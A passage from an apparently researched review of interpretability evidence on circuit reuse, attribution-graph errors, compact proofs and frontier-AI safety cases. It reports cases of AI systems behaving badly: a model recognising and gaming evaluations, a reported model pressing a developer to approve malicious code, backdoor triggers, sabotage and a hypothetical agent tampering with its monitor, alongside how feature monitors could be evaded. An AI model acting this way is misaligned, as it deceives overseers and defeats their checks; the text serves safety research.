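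In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) joined many more circuits, starting with 39 in the speech model HuBERT that each detect one English vowel or consonant. Pooling them worked badly because large circuits dominated small ones and units that helped one circuit interfered with another. They therefore rescaled the circuits and merged them matrix by matrix, keeping a merger only if every circuit involved stayed close to its original accuracy. A separate circuit determined whether the vowel or the consonant came first. The merged system transcribed 64.8% of two-sound syllables correctly, compared with 66.0% for the unmerged circuits.

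This is weak evidence about language models, partly because HuBERT processes sound. The merging procedure also created much of the sharing, so the result shows that the circuits can still work with shared weights, not that HuBERT normally shares them. The researchers, rather than the model, combined the two detected sounds by putting them into a template. HuBERT identifies the vowel and the consonant separately, whereas each step in a chain of reasoning needs the result of the previous one.

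### Vectors for steps of reasoning

Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoTrace*, looked for primitives in longer reasoning. They mainly studied Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, as it worked in writing on route planning, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and graph navigation. Much of the study concerns the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. The method has four steps:

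1. Record the activations at one layer for every token of the model's written reasoning, and sort them into 50 clusters.
2. Read the text around each cluster's tokens and label what the model is doing there, such as going to the nearest city.
3. Average the outputs of 35 selected attention heads over a cluster's tokens to get a primitive vector v.
4. Add the vector to the residual stream h while the model solves a problem, so that h becomes h + αv.

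A positive α should make the model perform the step more, and a negative α less. The vectors had the intended effects on route planning:

| Vector | Behaviour measured | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Share of routes built by going to the nearest city | +56.1% |
| Generate path | Number of different valid routes | +143.9% |
| Compute distance | Position of the first distance calculation | 86.5% earlier |
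| Final answer | Position of the final answer | 81.5% earlier |
| Compare and verify | Number of words about checking | +706.5% |

These figures are optimistic, since each is the largest effect across six layers and a range of strengths. The vectors also had side effects. The nearest-neighbour vector increased the number of routes by 72%, and every vector in the comparison made the first distance calculation happen earlier. An auditor therefore could not assume that each vector controls only one operation.

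Lippl and colleagues found a more selective effect using two vectors extracted from a simple task, naming the first or last point on a path. They injected these vectors while Phi-4 was solving a travelling salesperson problem. The "first" vector made the model mention the first city on its route more often, and the "last" vector did the same for the last city. Neither significantly increased mentions of the other city. The vectors therefore pass the transfer test between two quite different tasks.

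Lippl and colleagues also added vectors together. In Llama 3 8B, they extracted one vector for finding the end of a path and another for finding the point with the higher reward. A harder task combined the two by asking for the end point with the highest reward. The model could solve it only when the prompt included examples. When they added the sum of the two vectors to a prompt without examples, the model performed almost as well as it did with examples.

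This comes close to passing the prediction test, because neither vector came from the combined task. But adding vectors worked in only some of the other models tested. Even in Llama, the experiment shows only that the model can use the sum when given it, not that it forms such a sum when solving the task unaided.

*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) builds a theory on these findings. In this theory, a small set of primitives and rules for combining them generates an unbounded range of solutions. The paper is not an independent test, because it cites *AlgoTrace* as evidence and Momennejad co-wrote both.

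### Small circuits of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a small number of neurons can control a behaviour. Of the nearly half a million MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, about 100 were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject, as in "the parents are", and about 200 accounted for this behaviour almost completely. Earlier circuits looked much larger partly because researchers measured the output of an MLP block, after it had mixed its neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

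Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of the 257 neurons that mattered most, they picked 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". These groups matched the groups of features that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Strengthening or suppressing five of the six groups changed the answer as expected. By adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron, they could also make the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

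The neuron evidently does the same job for many states, but all 50 questions have the same form, so the experiment does not test whether the model reuses the neuron in other tasks. A small circuit is also not necessarily shared across tasks, since a model could use a different set of 100 neurons for each one.

### Tests on larger models

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) report the best evidence of reuse in a large model. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a list of items and asked it to find, for example, the fruit. An attention head sets where it attends by comparing a query, which is a vector at the current position, with a vector at each earlier position. In 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total, the query represented the search criterion.

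Sen Sharma and colleagues copied the queries of a set of attention heads from a prompt that asked for a fruit into one that asked for a vehicle from a different list. The model then favoured the fruit in the new list 86% of the time. The same heads worked for finding people by profession (84%), less well for nationality (50%), and hardly at all for words that rhyme (4%). On prompts that the model normally answered correctly, disabling these heads cut accuracy to 22.5%, while disabling the same number of random heads left it at 99.6%.

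The criterion also carried over to other languages, list formats and some other selection tasks, so it passes the transfer test. It partly passed the prediction test too. When the researchers added the query for "fruit" to the query for "vehicle", the model selected an item that was a fruit or a vehicle 65% of the time.

But the heads had little effect when the question came before the list. In that case, the model seems to mark matching items as it reads them and look for the marks later. So it can handle the same request by two mechanisms, depending on the order of the prompt. An auditor who had studied only lists followed by questions would have missed the second mechanism.

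*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. The models read short stories in which two characters each fill a container, then answered questions about what one character believes a container holds. The researchers found a pattern they call a lookback. The model puts one copy of a reference next to a piece of information and another at a later position, where attention heads can use it as a pointer to fetch the information.

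In one experiment on the 70B model, the answer was "coffee" for the original prompt and "tea" for the donor prompt. Copying the donor's pointer into the original prompt made the model answer "beer", because the pointer now referred to the first drink in the original story. The proposed algorithm had predicted this unusual result. The model uses lookbacks for three purposes within the task, so one explanation covers several steps, but the lookbacks occur at different depths and need not use the same heads. The experiment also moved a pointer between two stories of the same kind, so it does not show that the mechanism transfers to another task.

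### Whether shared parts are only general machinery

Tasks may share components only in the way that unrelated programs share an operating system. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found 17 components in Llama 3.2 3B that belonged to the circuits for all six of its tasks. Fourteen were whole MLP blocks, and two tasks could use entirely different features within the same block. The other three were attention heads. One of them mostly attended to the start of the text, which often means that a head is idle. Tasks can also share only the components that produce the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects* acknowledges this problem in its own comparison, since both of its tasks required a yes or no.

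The objection holds against evidence that rests only on overlap, but not against the evidence from filter heads. Disabling general machinery should harm almost every task, but disabling the heads found for the task of checking whether an item is present left accuracy on that task at 98.6%. Transplanting general machinery also should not carry over something as specific as a search for fruit, which the filter-head transplant did.

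A harder version of the objection is that a shared head may not do the same thing in each task. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave five models statements about which points in a graph were linked. One task asked whether A led to C through B, and the other asked whether A linked directly to C. Changing the question changed how strongly the same heads influenced later parts of the model. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, editing an early activation made the model read a different statement from the one the question specified, and the same heads then responded to that other statement.

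Mohapatra and Bassett tested how much this mattered by predicting one head's response to a change in another. In Gemma, predictions from a description specific to the current task had 53.6% less error than predictions from an average of the descriptions for both tasks. In Qwen the improvement was 5.0%, so a single description for both tasks would have worked almost as well.

A head whose behaviour changes in this way could still be a primitive if it performs the same operation on different targets, as a filter head does when it searches for fruit or for vehicles. An auditor would then need to know both what the head does and what determines its target. Even a fully understood primitive may reveal little about safety, since an induction head, for example, copies a password the same way it copies a line of poetry.

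### Whether the tasks were chosen to fit

Researchers usually test for reuse between tasks that they expect to share parts. Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because they thought it might need a similar process to the indirect-object task. Mondorf and colleagues used string operations that are related by design. A high rate of reuse between such tasks is weak evidence of the rate among a model's tasks in general.

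Behavioural research has a similar problem. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) tested whether models could carry out new sequences of operations after training on others. Performance fell as the new sequences differed more from those in training in where operations appeared and which appeared together. The paper concludes that many positive results for models that answer without writing out the steps may be artefacts of benchmark design.

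Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) give the best reply to this objection in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They started with one task and then searched for others that used the same part of the model. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences of a given length ending in a given word. Three attention heads tracked how far the sentence was from its target length, and their combined output grew as the end approached.

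The model also inferred unstated lengths. When a prompt contained two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third would be the same length. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with activations from a prompt with shorter strings, and the model then predicted a shorter third string. It stored lengths in a similar form for random strings, DNA sequences and sentences.

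The researchers then used the output of the three heads to search ordinary text, without deciding in advance which tasks to look for. They found uses as different as predicting the end of a tweet quoted in a news article and laying out a table in plain text. The heads also organise lengths and positions in the same geometric pattern that earlier work found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where it helps the model decide when to break a line. Searching this way greatly reduces the problem of hand-picked tasks. However, activity in a head shows only where the head might matter, and an intervention is still needed to show that the model relies on it there.

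### How far the evidence reaches

Larger models have not consistently provided stronger evidence of reuse. The evidence from the largest model here, which has 405 billion parameters, covers only one task.

| Candidate | Largest model studied | Kind of task | Strongest result across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| String-editing circuits | 58 million parameters | Editing short strings | Transfer between some pairs |
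| Inhibition and mover heads | GPT-2 Medium, about 350 million | Choosing a name or colour | Transfer |
| "Say a capital" neuron | Llama 3.1 8B | One form of question | Not tested |
| Primitive vectors | Phi-4, 14 billion | Multi-step reasoning | Transfer, and prediction in some models |
| Filter heads | Llama, 70 billion | Selecting from a list | Transfer, and prediction in part |
| Countdown heads | Llama 3.1 70B | Tracking length | Overlap, with causal tests within tasks |
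| Lookbacks | Llama 3.1 405B | Short stories about beliefs | Not tested |

Most of the tasks are also easy for current models and need only one- or two-word answers. *AlgoTrace* covers much longer reasoning, but measures it by fairly simple signs, such as the number of routes or of words about checking. None of the experiments involves an agent working for hours on a software project or a model trying to deceive someone. They show that reuse exists, but do not estimate how much of a model's behaviour depends on it.

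The prediction test has the least evidence. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* used the internal representations of nine models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, to make predictions about held-out combined tasks. But it predicted how each ability would develop during training, not what a trained model would do with a particular input. An audit would need one team to list a model's parts and a second to choose new combinations of them. The first team would then have to predict the model's answers, including its mistakes, before anyone ran the model.

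## Whether knowing the parts explains the whole

To predict what a model will do with a new combination of parts, an auditor needs a description of each part and rules for how the parts combine, and those rules have to stay accurate over many steps. Sharkey and colleagues write that reverse engineering has to describe how components interact. When Mondorf and colleagues merged two string-editing circuits, the merged circuit gained an ability that neither had alone.

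### How many interactions there are

Parts combine simply if each has the same effect whatever else is active, so that the effect of two parts together is the sum of their separate effects. An interaction is any departure from that sum. Suppose parts A and B each raise the score of a harmful answer by 1 on their own, but raise it by 5 together. The interaction accounts for 3 of the 5, and an auditor who studied A and B separately would miss it.

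Among 100 parts there are

100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs and 100 × 99 × 98 / 6 = 161,700 triples.

Software could test all of these, although each test would have to cover many inputs. It could not test every group of every size, because there are about 10³⁰ groups. The auditor therefore needs a reason to believe that groups above some size add nothing new.

Feature lists for real models have far more than 100 entries. The list that Anthropic researchers built to trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which make about 450 trillion pairs. But only about 235 features are active at a typical token, and these make about 27,500 pairs. An auditor could examine that many pairs for one prompt, but would not learn which other features might be active together on another.

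*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured how much features interact in a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the activations of several layers from a single set of features. At a typical MLP neuron, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total input from features, so the neuron's output depended on a mixture. Penalising such mixtures in training raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. This suggests that researchers can choose features that interact less.

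The same paper found unusually strong interactions in a version of the model with a hidden trigger. They occurred at the trigger and at some words of the malicious response, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of either. A list describing each feature separately would leave out this evidence.

### How errors build up

Suppose an explanation has 20 steps and each step is right on 98% of inputs. If the errors are independent, the whole explanation is right on 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of inputs. If each step is right on 95%, the figure falls to 36%. Each step would have to be right on about 99.7% of inputs for the whole explanation to be right on 95%.

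Errors may not be independent, and this can help or hurt:

| Accuracy of each step | Whole explanation, if errors never coincide | If errors are independent | If errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60% | 67% | 98% |
| 95% | 0% | 36% | 95% |

If the steps all fail on the same inputs, such as texts in a rare language, the explanation fails only on those inputs, but if each step fails on different inputs, the explanation fails on all of them. An auditor should not be too reassured by the right-hand column, because the inputs on which all the steps fail may be the unusual ones that matter most.

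Treating each step as right or wrong also leaves out what later layers do with an error. Suppose that each layer multiplies an existing error by at most K and adds a new error of at most e. The total error ε after layer ℓ then satisfies

ε(ℓ) ≤ K · ε(ℓ−1) + e.

With e = 0.01 and 20 layers, the error stays below 0.02 if K is 0.5 and cannot exceed 0.2 if K is 1. If K is 2, the limit is over 10,000. Real errors rarely combine in the worst way, so the actual error may be far below the limit, but someone who wants a guarantee has to rule out the worst case.

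### Circuit tracing and its error terms

Circuit tracing, the method behind the Dallas and 36 + 59 results, shows how large these errors are in practice. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. They then freeze the attention patterns and add error terms, which are corrections that make the replacement match the original model exactly on one prompt. The result is called the local replacement model.

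From this they drew an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can work backwards from the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore pruned the graphs, typically removing nine tenths of the nodes at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained.

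Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so influence can't be traced back past them. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines two scores that measure how much this matters. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the answer that passes through no error node. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's incoming influence that comes from nodes other than error nodes, with more weight on nodes that affect the answer more.

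Ameisen and colleagues reported the following results, mostly for an 18-layer research model:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Same top prediction as the original, without error terms | About 50% of prompts |
| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs | 11.5% (21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Replacement score on a representative prompt | 0.61 |
| Completeness score on the same prompt | 0.80 |
| Rank correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and the effect of removing it | 0.72 |
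| Similarity of the two models' responses to a disturbance, one layer later | About 0.8, where 1 is the same direction |

The test behind the 50% figure was fairly hard because the researchers left out tokens the original model predicted with high confidence. The last row is more worrying for an auditor. The local replacement model matches the original exactly on the undisturbed prompt, but their responses to a disturbance drift further apart with each layer. The direction of the replacement model's response becomes gradually less accurate, and its size can be badly wrong. An exact match on one prompt therefore does not show that the two models work in the same way.

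Lindsey and colleagues used this method and got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some of the method's failures concern what an auditor would want to know. When a user asked for malware using scrambled spelling and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what led to the refusal.

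Frozen attention patterns hide other steps. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature marking B as correct, but doesn't show how the model identified B as correct. Graphs also show only active features, so they don't show when the model answers because something has switched off a feature for declining to answer.

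### Better scores and cheaper graphs

Later transcoders have done better on the same measures. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. *Cross-Layer TopK*, from November 2026, reached a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902, compared with 0.577 and 0.894 for separate transcoders at each layer with the same number of active features. The two papers used different test conditions, so *CLT-Forge*'s higher scores do not show that its method is better.

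How closely a replacement model matches the original depends much on the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model gave the same top prediction as the original on 98.7% of tokens, but this was on a narrow set of prompts about one kind of task. A high score can also require a longer explanation. A graph that includes every neuron would not help anyone understand the model better, yet it has a perfect replacement score, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes.

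Graphs now take much less work to produce and read. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), computing one takes seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and a minute or two for a 14-billion-parameter model. Ameisen and colleagues had to group related features by hand. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model for this, and it found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. They then used it to annotate 1,000 graphs and pick out those worth a person examining. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the descriptions as well, and found groups of features that helped a jailbreak get harmful advice from Llama 3.1 8B.

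These tools would also have to stay accurate as the model changes. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) rewrote a single fact in a model's weights and kept the old transcoder. The median replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about that fact but barely changed on neighbouring prompts. Training the transcoder further on general text did not reverse the drop. An auditor who checked the transcoder only on ordinary text after an update could therefore miss that it no longer described the changed part of the model.

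### Why many graphs do not make a general account

An attribution graph is like a tangent to a curve. It matches the model on one prompt and may still be a good approximation on similar prompts. A million tangents would describe the whole curve only if we also knew how sharply it could bend between them. In the sleeper-agent experiment, changing one digit of the year completely changed the model's behaviour, and no number of graphs for prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have shown this change.

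Much smaller changes can alter the features an auditor reads. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five small language models. They replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. Averaged over layers, the Jaccard overlap between the two sets ranged from 0.37 to 0.79. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.13 and 0.54. In one example, features about workplace culture replaced features about growing a pathogen.

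Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself rather than the tools. The model changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-word substitutions, so some of the features probably should have changed too. But an auditor who looked only at the features could not tell which of their changes reflected a change in the model.

The same features also don't reliably recur when the model does the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No feature was active on all twelve, and larger transcoders tended to have even more specialised features. Someone combining the graphs would have to decide which features count as the same part.

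Researchers can instead look for connections that do not depend on the prompt, by calculating how strongly one feature's output would feed into another. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of these connections were interference. Because millions of features share the same residual stream, two features can appear strongly connected even if they are never active together. When the researchers restricted the analysis to features used in addition, they found a readable circuit that covered 10,000 sums.

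Outside such a narrow domain, they filtered out interference by favouring pairs of features that are active together in a large sample of text. This made the connections easier to interpret, but it could remove the ones an auditor is looking for. If two features become active together only after a rare trigger that is missing from the sample, their connection looks just like interference.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

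A stricter way to test a general explanation is to prove something with it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP blocks. The models had learned to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The researchers aimed to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs.

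The simplest proof is to run the model on every input. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the model, but each extra number in the input would make the proof at least 64 times longer. Gross and colleagues found that the head attends more strongly to larger numbers, largely regardless of their order, and copies the number it attends to. They used this to avoid most of the computation.

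One proof relies on how a single attention head averages the numbers it attends to. If the model is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on a more varied input made from the same numbers, so the computer has to check only the simpler ones. Shorter proofs also use the finding that attention grows steadily with the size of a number, so a single worst case can cover all sufficiently small numbers.

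| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the detailed explanation of the head | 2 million | 70.2% |

The models' real accuracy is the same in every row. The guarantee falls because a proof must cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. For example, the head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each roughly a very simple matrix plus noise. The noise in the final product is small. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, they could not rule out that the noise in one would reinforce the noise in the next. Their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

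They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a real network. One option they suggest is to settle for guarantees about typical cases. That would be a real concession for auditors, since a backdoor is not a typical case.

Compact proofs can also be used to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that a tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one. Among the tiny models, those that matched the simplified description more closely got better guarantees from proofs of the same length. In later work on small networks that carry out a mathematical operation, Wu and colleagues also got a tighter bound from a more detailed explanation without lengthening the proof.

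People had to write these proofs by hand for each kind of model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how software could, in principle, build one from a crosscoder. The proof uses the inequality given earlier to add up the errors layer by layer, and part of the new error at each layer comes from interactions between features. The method gives informative bounds for individual MLP layers, but the error accumulated across the whole 33-million-parameter model is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

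### Verifying within a stated scope

Some researchers conclude that interpretability should aim for "debuggability" instead of proofs about everything a frontier model might do. Engineers would define a limited set of inputs, find the mechanism behind a failure on those inputs, and change it. They would then prove that the failure cannot occur anywhere in the set and that the change has not broken anything else there. Software engineers already work this way when they prove that a particular routine handles memory safely, even though nobody can prove that a web browser will never crash.

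This avoids two of the difficulties with circuits. The explanation need not be the only correct one, as long as it holds for every input in the set. If the model has a second pathway to the same failure, the attempted proof should fail or produce an input that uses that pathway, whereas tests on a sample of prompts could miss it.

Ladner and Althoff took a step in this direction. For a given sentence and layer, they defined a region that contains the activations of the sentence's paraphrases. They then used verification software to find a number δ such that, for every point h in the region,

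‖MLP(h) − transcoder(h)‖∞ ≤ δ.

The left-hand side is the largest difference in any single coordinate. A small δ guarantees that the transcoder is accurate throughout the region, including at untested points. In GPT-2, the differences were substantial at every layer and grew in later layers. Training a sparse autoencoder with verification in mind reduced its proven limit by about 90%. Even so, the researchers could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would stay among the top 20 throughout the region.

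Ladner and Althoff propose verifying a whole model block by block. Each block's possible outputs would have to fit inside the region already verified for the next block, so that errors could not grow unnoticed from one layer to the next. This does not work yet. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, the verified region is about five times too small. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers provable guarantees for circuits, but Ladner and Althoff describe it as work on vision models.

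A proof's scope can also exclude the dangerous cases. For example, a proof that covers only prompts dated 2023 gives no assurance about prompts dated 2024. The property to prove must also be precise. "The model never outputs a word from this list" is precise enough, but "the model never deceives the user" is not. Engineers could try to prove that a feature for deception stays inactive, but Ladner and Althoff warn that even an accurate set of features may lack one for the unsafe behaviour.

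Scoped proofs therefore work best for systems with restricted inputs. A form with ten fields and 100 options in each allows 10²⁰ different inputs, too many to test one by one, but a proof might cover them all. A developer could keep the system within the proof's guarantee by rejecting any input outside the form. A general-purpose assistant has no such limit on its inputs, because its users can type anything.

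## What a safety case can claim under each possibility

The developer of a general-purpose assistant still has to decide whether to release it and justify the decision. One way to justify it is with a safety case, an approach that comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Companies in these industries once showed that a product was safe by following fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not encourage companies to assess all the dangers of their own systems, and safety cases emerged as the alternative.

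### Four parts

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

- **Objective:** how safe the system has to be. In their example, the chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below 1 in 10 million per year.
- **Argument:** a hierarchy of smaller claims that together imply the system meets the objective.
- **Evidence:** whatever supports those claims, such as test results, expert reports and attempts by outsiders to make the system misbehave.
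- **Scope:** the conditions under which the argument holds, including the version of the model, who can use it and which safeguards are running. In the example, the developer must write a new case once better prompting and tools have improved the model by more than an expected year's progress.

In a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. An interpretability search that finds nothing therefore supports a claim of safety only if it would probably have found any danger that was there. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence for this, and some critics think safety cases give false assurance.

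The simplest argument in a safety case is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, calls that argument "pretty dubious" for simple forms of sabotage, since an unmonitored model can already do a lot of damage. A developer that drops this argument must argue either that safeguards would stop the model or that the model will not attempt the harm. Interpretability is mainly relevant to the second claim.

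### A safety case built on features

Roger Grosse of Anthropic outlined such an argument in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024). ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy that applies to models that could, for example, enable catastrophic misuse or carry out AI research by themselves. The interpretability sketch is an argument that a model could not sabotage the company or its oversight without activating features that the company monitors. Several steps assume that the list of features is complete enough (coverage), or that a feature does the same job wherever it appears (reuse).

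| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Extract features from the model with sparse autoencoders or a similar tool | Coverage: the list includes the features that sabotage would need |
| Pick out features of concern, partly by seeing which become active when researchers instruct or perturb the model to misbehave | Reuse: the same features are active when the model misbehaves unprompted |
| Train model organisms to misbehave, switch these features off, and check that the harmful behaviour stops | Reuse between the model organisms and the real model, and coverage of every other route to the behaviour |
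| Steer features so that the model believes it is in a test, or unmonitored, and compare its behaviour | Reuse: the features affect its beliefs in the same way in every situation |
| Monitor the features in deployment, and withdraw the model if the most worrying ones activate more than a handful of times | Coverage: no sabotage can happen without them |
| Have one team build a misaligned model that tries to evade the monitoring while another tries to catch it | Reuse: real misalignment would involve the same features |

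Keeping the features out of the training process is a further precaution that applies whether or not the model's behaviour is compositional. If training rewarded the model for keeping a feature inactive, the model might learn to behave badly without activating it.

The second step is the hardest. The most worrying features represent things like the intent to carry out a harmful plan, so they should almost never be active in ordinary use. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that feature extraction generally learns only features that are active on some of the inputs. Researchers would have to get those features from somewhere else, such as an earlier version of the model or transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not write itself, and hope that they carry over.

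Features that are worrying only in some contexts are easier to find. For example, researchers could find a deception feature while a model harmlessly plays a dishonest car salesman, and the same feature might activate when the model assures someone that code with a backdoor is safe. Goldowsky-Dill thinks researchers could gather enough evidence to show that this kind of transfer is likely, but not enough to be highly confident of it.

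Defenders of the sketch can concede that finding the most worrying features is an open problem and suggest two changes. A rule could combine several features, for instance by raising an alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active and features for a fictional character's thoughts are not. The same argument could also use circuits instead of features. Both changes make the sketch depend more on how parts combine.

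The third step has a gap that better features would not close. If switching off a feature stops sabotage in ten model organisms, then those ten needed the feature to sabotage, but the deployed model may use another mechanism. The ten are decent evidence about the deployed model if plans of every kind pass through one shared representation of intent. If each form of sabotage has its own mechanism, they provide little evidence about forms that nobody trained a model to show. Grosse's document states that none of its sketches fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

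### What the unexplained share costs

Suppose that a developer can explain only part of what a model does. Let c be its coverage, the share of use that the explanation accounts for, and let e be the highest failure rate that the explanation allows there. The developer knows the rest only from testing, which shows a failure rate of at most u. Then

total failure rate ≤ c · e + (1 − c) · u.

Take c = 0.9 and e = 10⁻⁶, so the developer can explain nine tenths of use and guarantee at most one failure in a million there. For the remaining tenth, suppose that 10,000 tests, drawn at random from that kind of use, produced no failures. If the true failure rate were u, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − u)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when u is about 3 in 10,000, which is therefore the upper limit at 95% confidence. The total is

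0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.000031,

or about 3 in 100,000. The unexplained tenth contributes 97% of it.

| Case | Explained share adds (per million uses) | Unexplained share adds | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.9 | 30 | 30.9 |
| A perfect explanation of the same 90% | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Coverage of 99% | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 100,000 clean tests instead of 10,000 | 0.9 | 3 | 3.9 |
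| No explanation at all | 0 | 300 | 300 |

Making the explanation more accurate barely lowers the limit, but extending it to 99% of use cuts the limit by a factor of almost eight, about as much as running ten times as many tests. Without any explanation, the developer could reach the original limit with about 97,000 clean tests, which software might run cheaply. On this arithmetic alone, running the extra 87,000 tests would cost less than explaining 90% of a frontier model.

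The developer also has to justify the value of e. Showing a rate of one in a million by testing would take about 3 million tests without a failure, and the evidence would then come from the tests rather than the explanation. The value has to follow from the explanation itself, which is difficult when small errors in each step can compound. Someone must also be able to tell whether the explanation covers a given input, because otherwise the developer can't draw test cases from the unexplained share.

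A limit of 3 in 100,000 is weak for a widely used model. At a billion uses a year, it allows about 31,000 failures. To meet the objective in the example from Buhl and colleagues, the average chance that one of these failures leads to 1,000 deaths would have to be below about 3 in a trillion. Monitoring, limits on access and other safeguards would have to reduce the chance to that level. The limit also applies only to the average failure rate, so a model that meant to do harm could stay within it by saving its few failures for the occasions when they would matter most.

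### When tests no longer measure use

The limit u assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose instead that it recognises a share r of the tests and behaves well in all of those. Ten thousand clean tests then show only that

(1 − r) · u ≤ 0.0003, so u ≤ 0.0003 / (1 − r).

If the model recognises 90% of tests, u rises to 3 in 1,000, and the limit on the total rises tenfold to about 3 in 10,000. If it recognises 99%, that limit is about 3 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, no number of tests can set a limit, so u could be as high as 1 and the model might fail in the whole unexplained tenth of its use.

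A developer also cannot infer r from the results, because a better record could mean that the model fails less or that it recognises more tests. This ambiguity has already caused a dispute. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports on an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model pressed a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

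The explained share does not have this weakness if the explanation describes what the model computes rather than just how it behaved in tests. So the best reason to seek an explanation is that it can still be valid when tests fail. Even a partial explanation could help if it showed how the model recognises tests and let researchers switch that ability off. They could then rerun the tests and get an estimate of u closer to the rate in real use.

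### The strongest claim available

The highest value c can reach depends on whether the model reuses its parts. The three possibilities support different safety claims, such as claims about whether a coding agent will tamper with the system that monitors it.

| If the model's parts are | Strongest claim from interpretability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable throughout | Absence of a mechanism | "Nothing in the model leads it to tamper with its monitor." |
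| Reusable in some kinds of task | Absence within a scope | "Nothing does so while it handles requests of this form." |
| Not reusable | Supporting evidence only | "In the 500 sessions we examined, we found no sign of it." |

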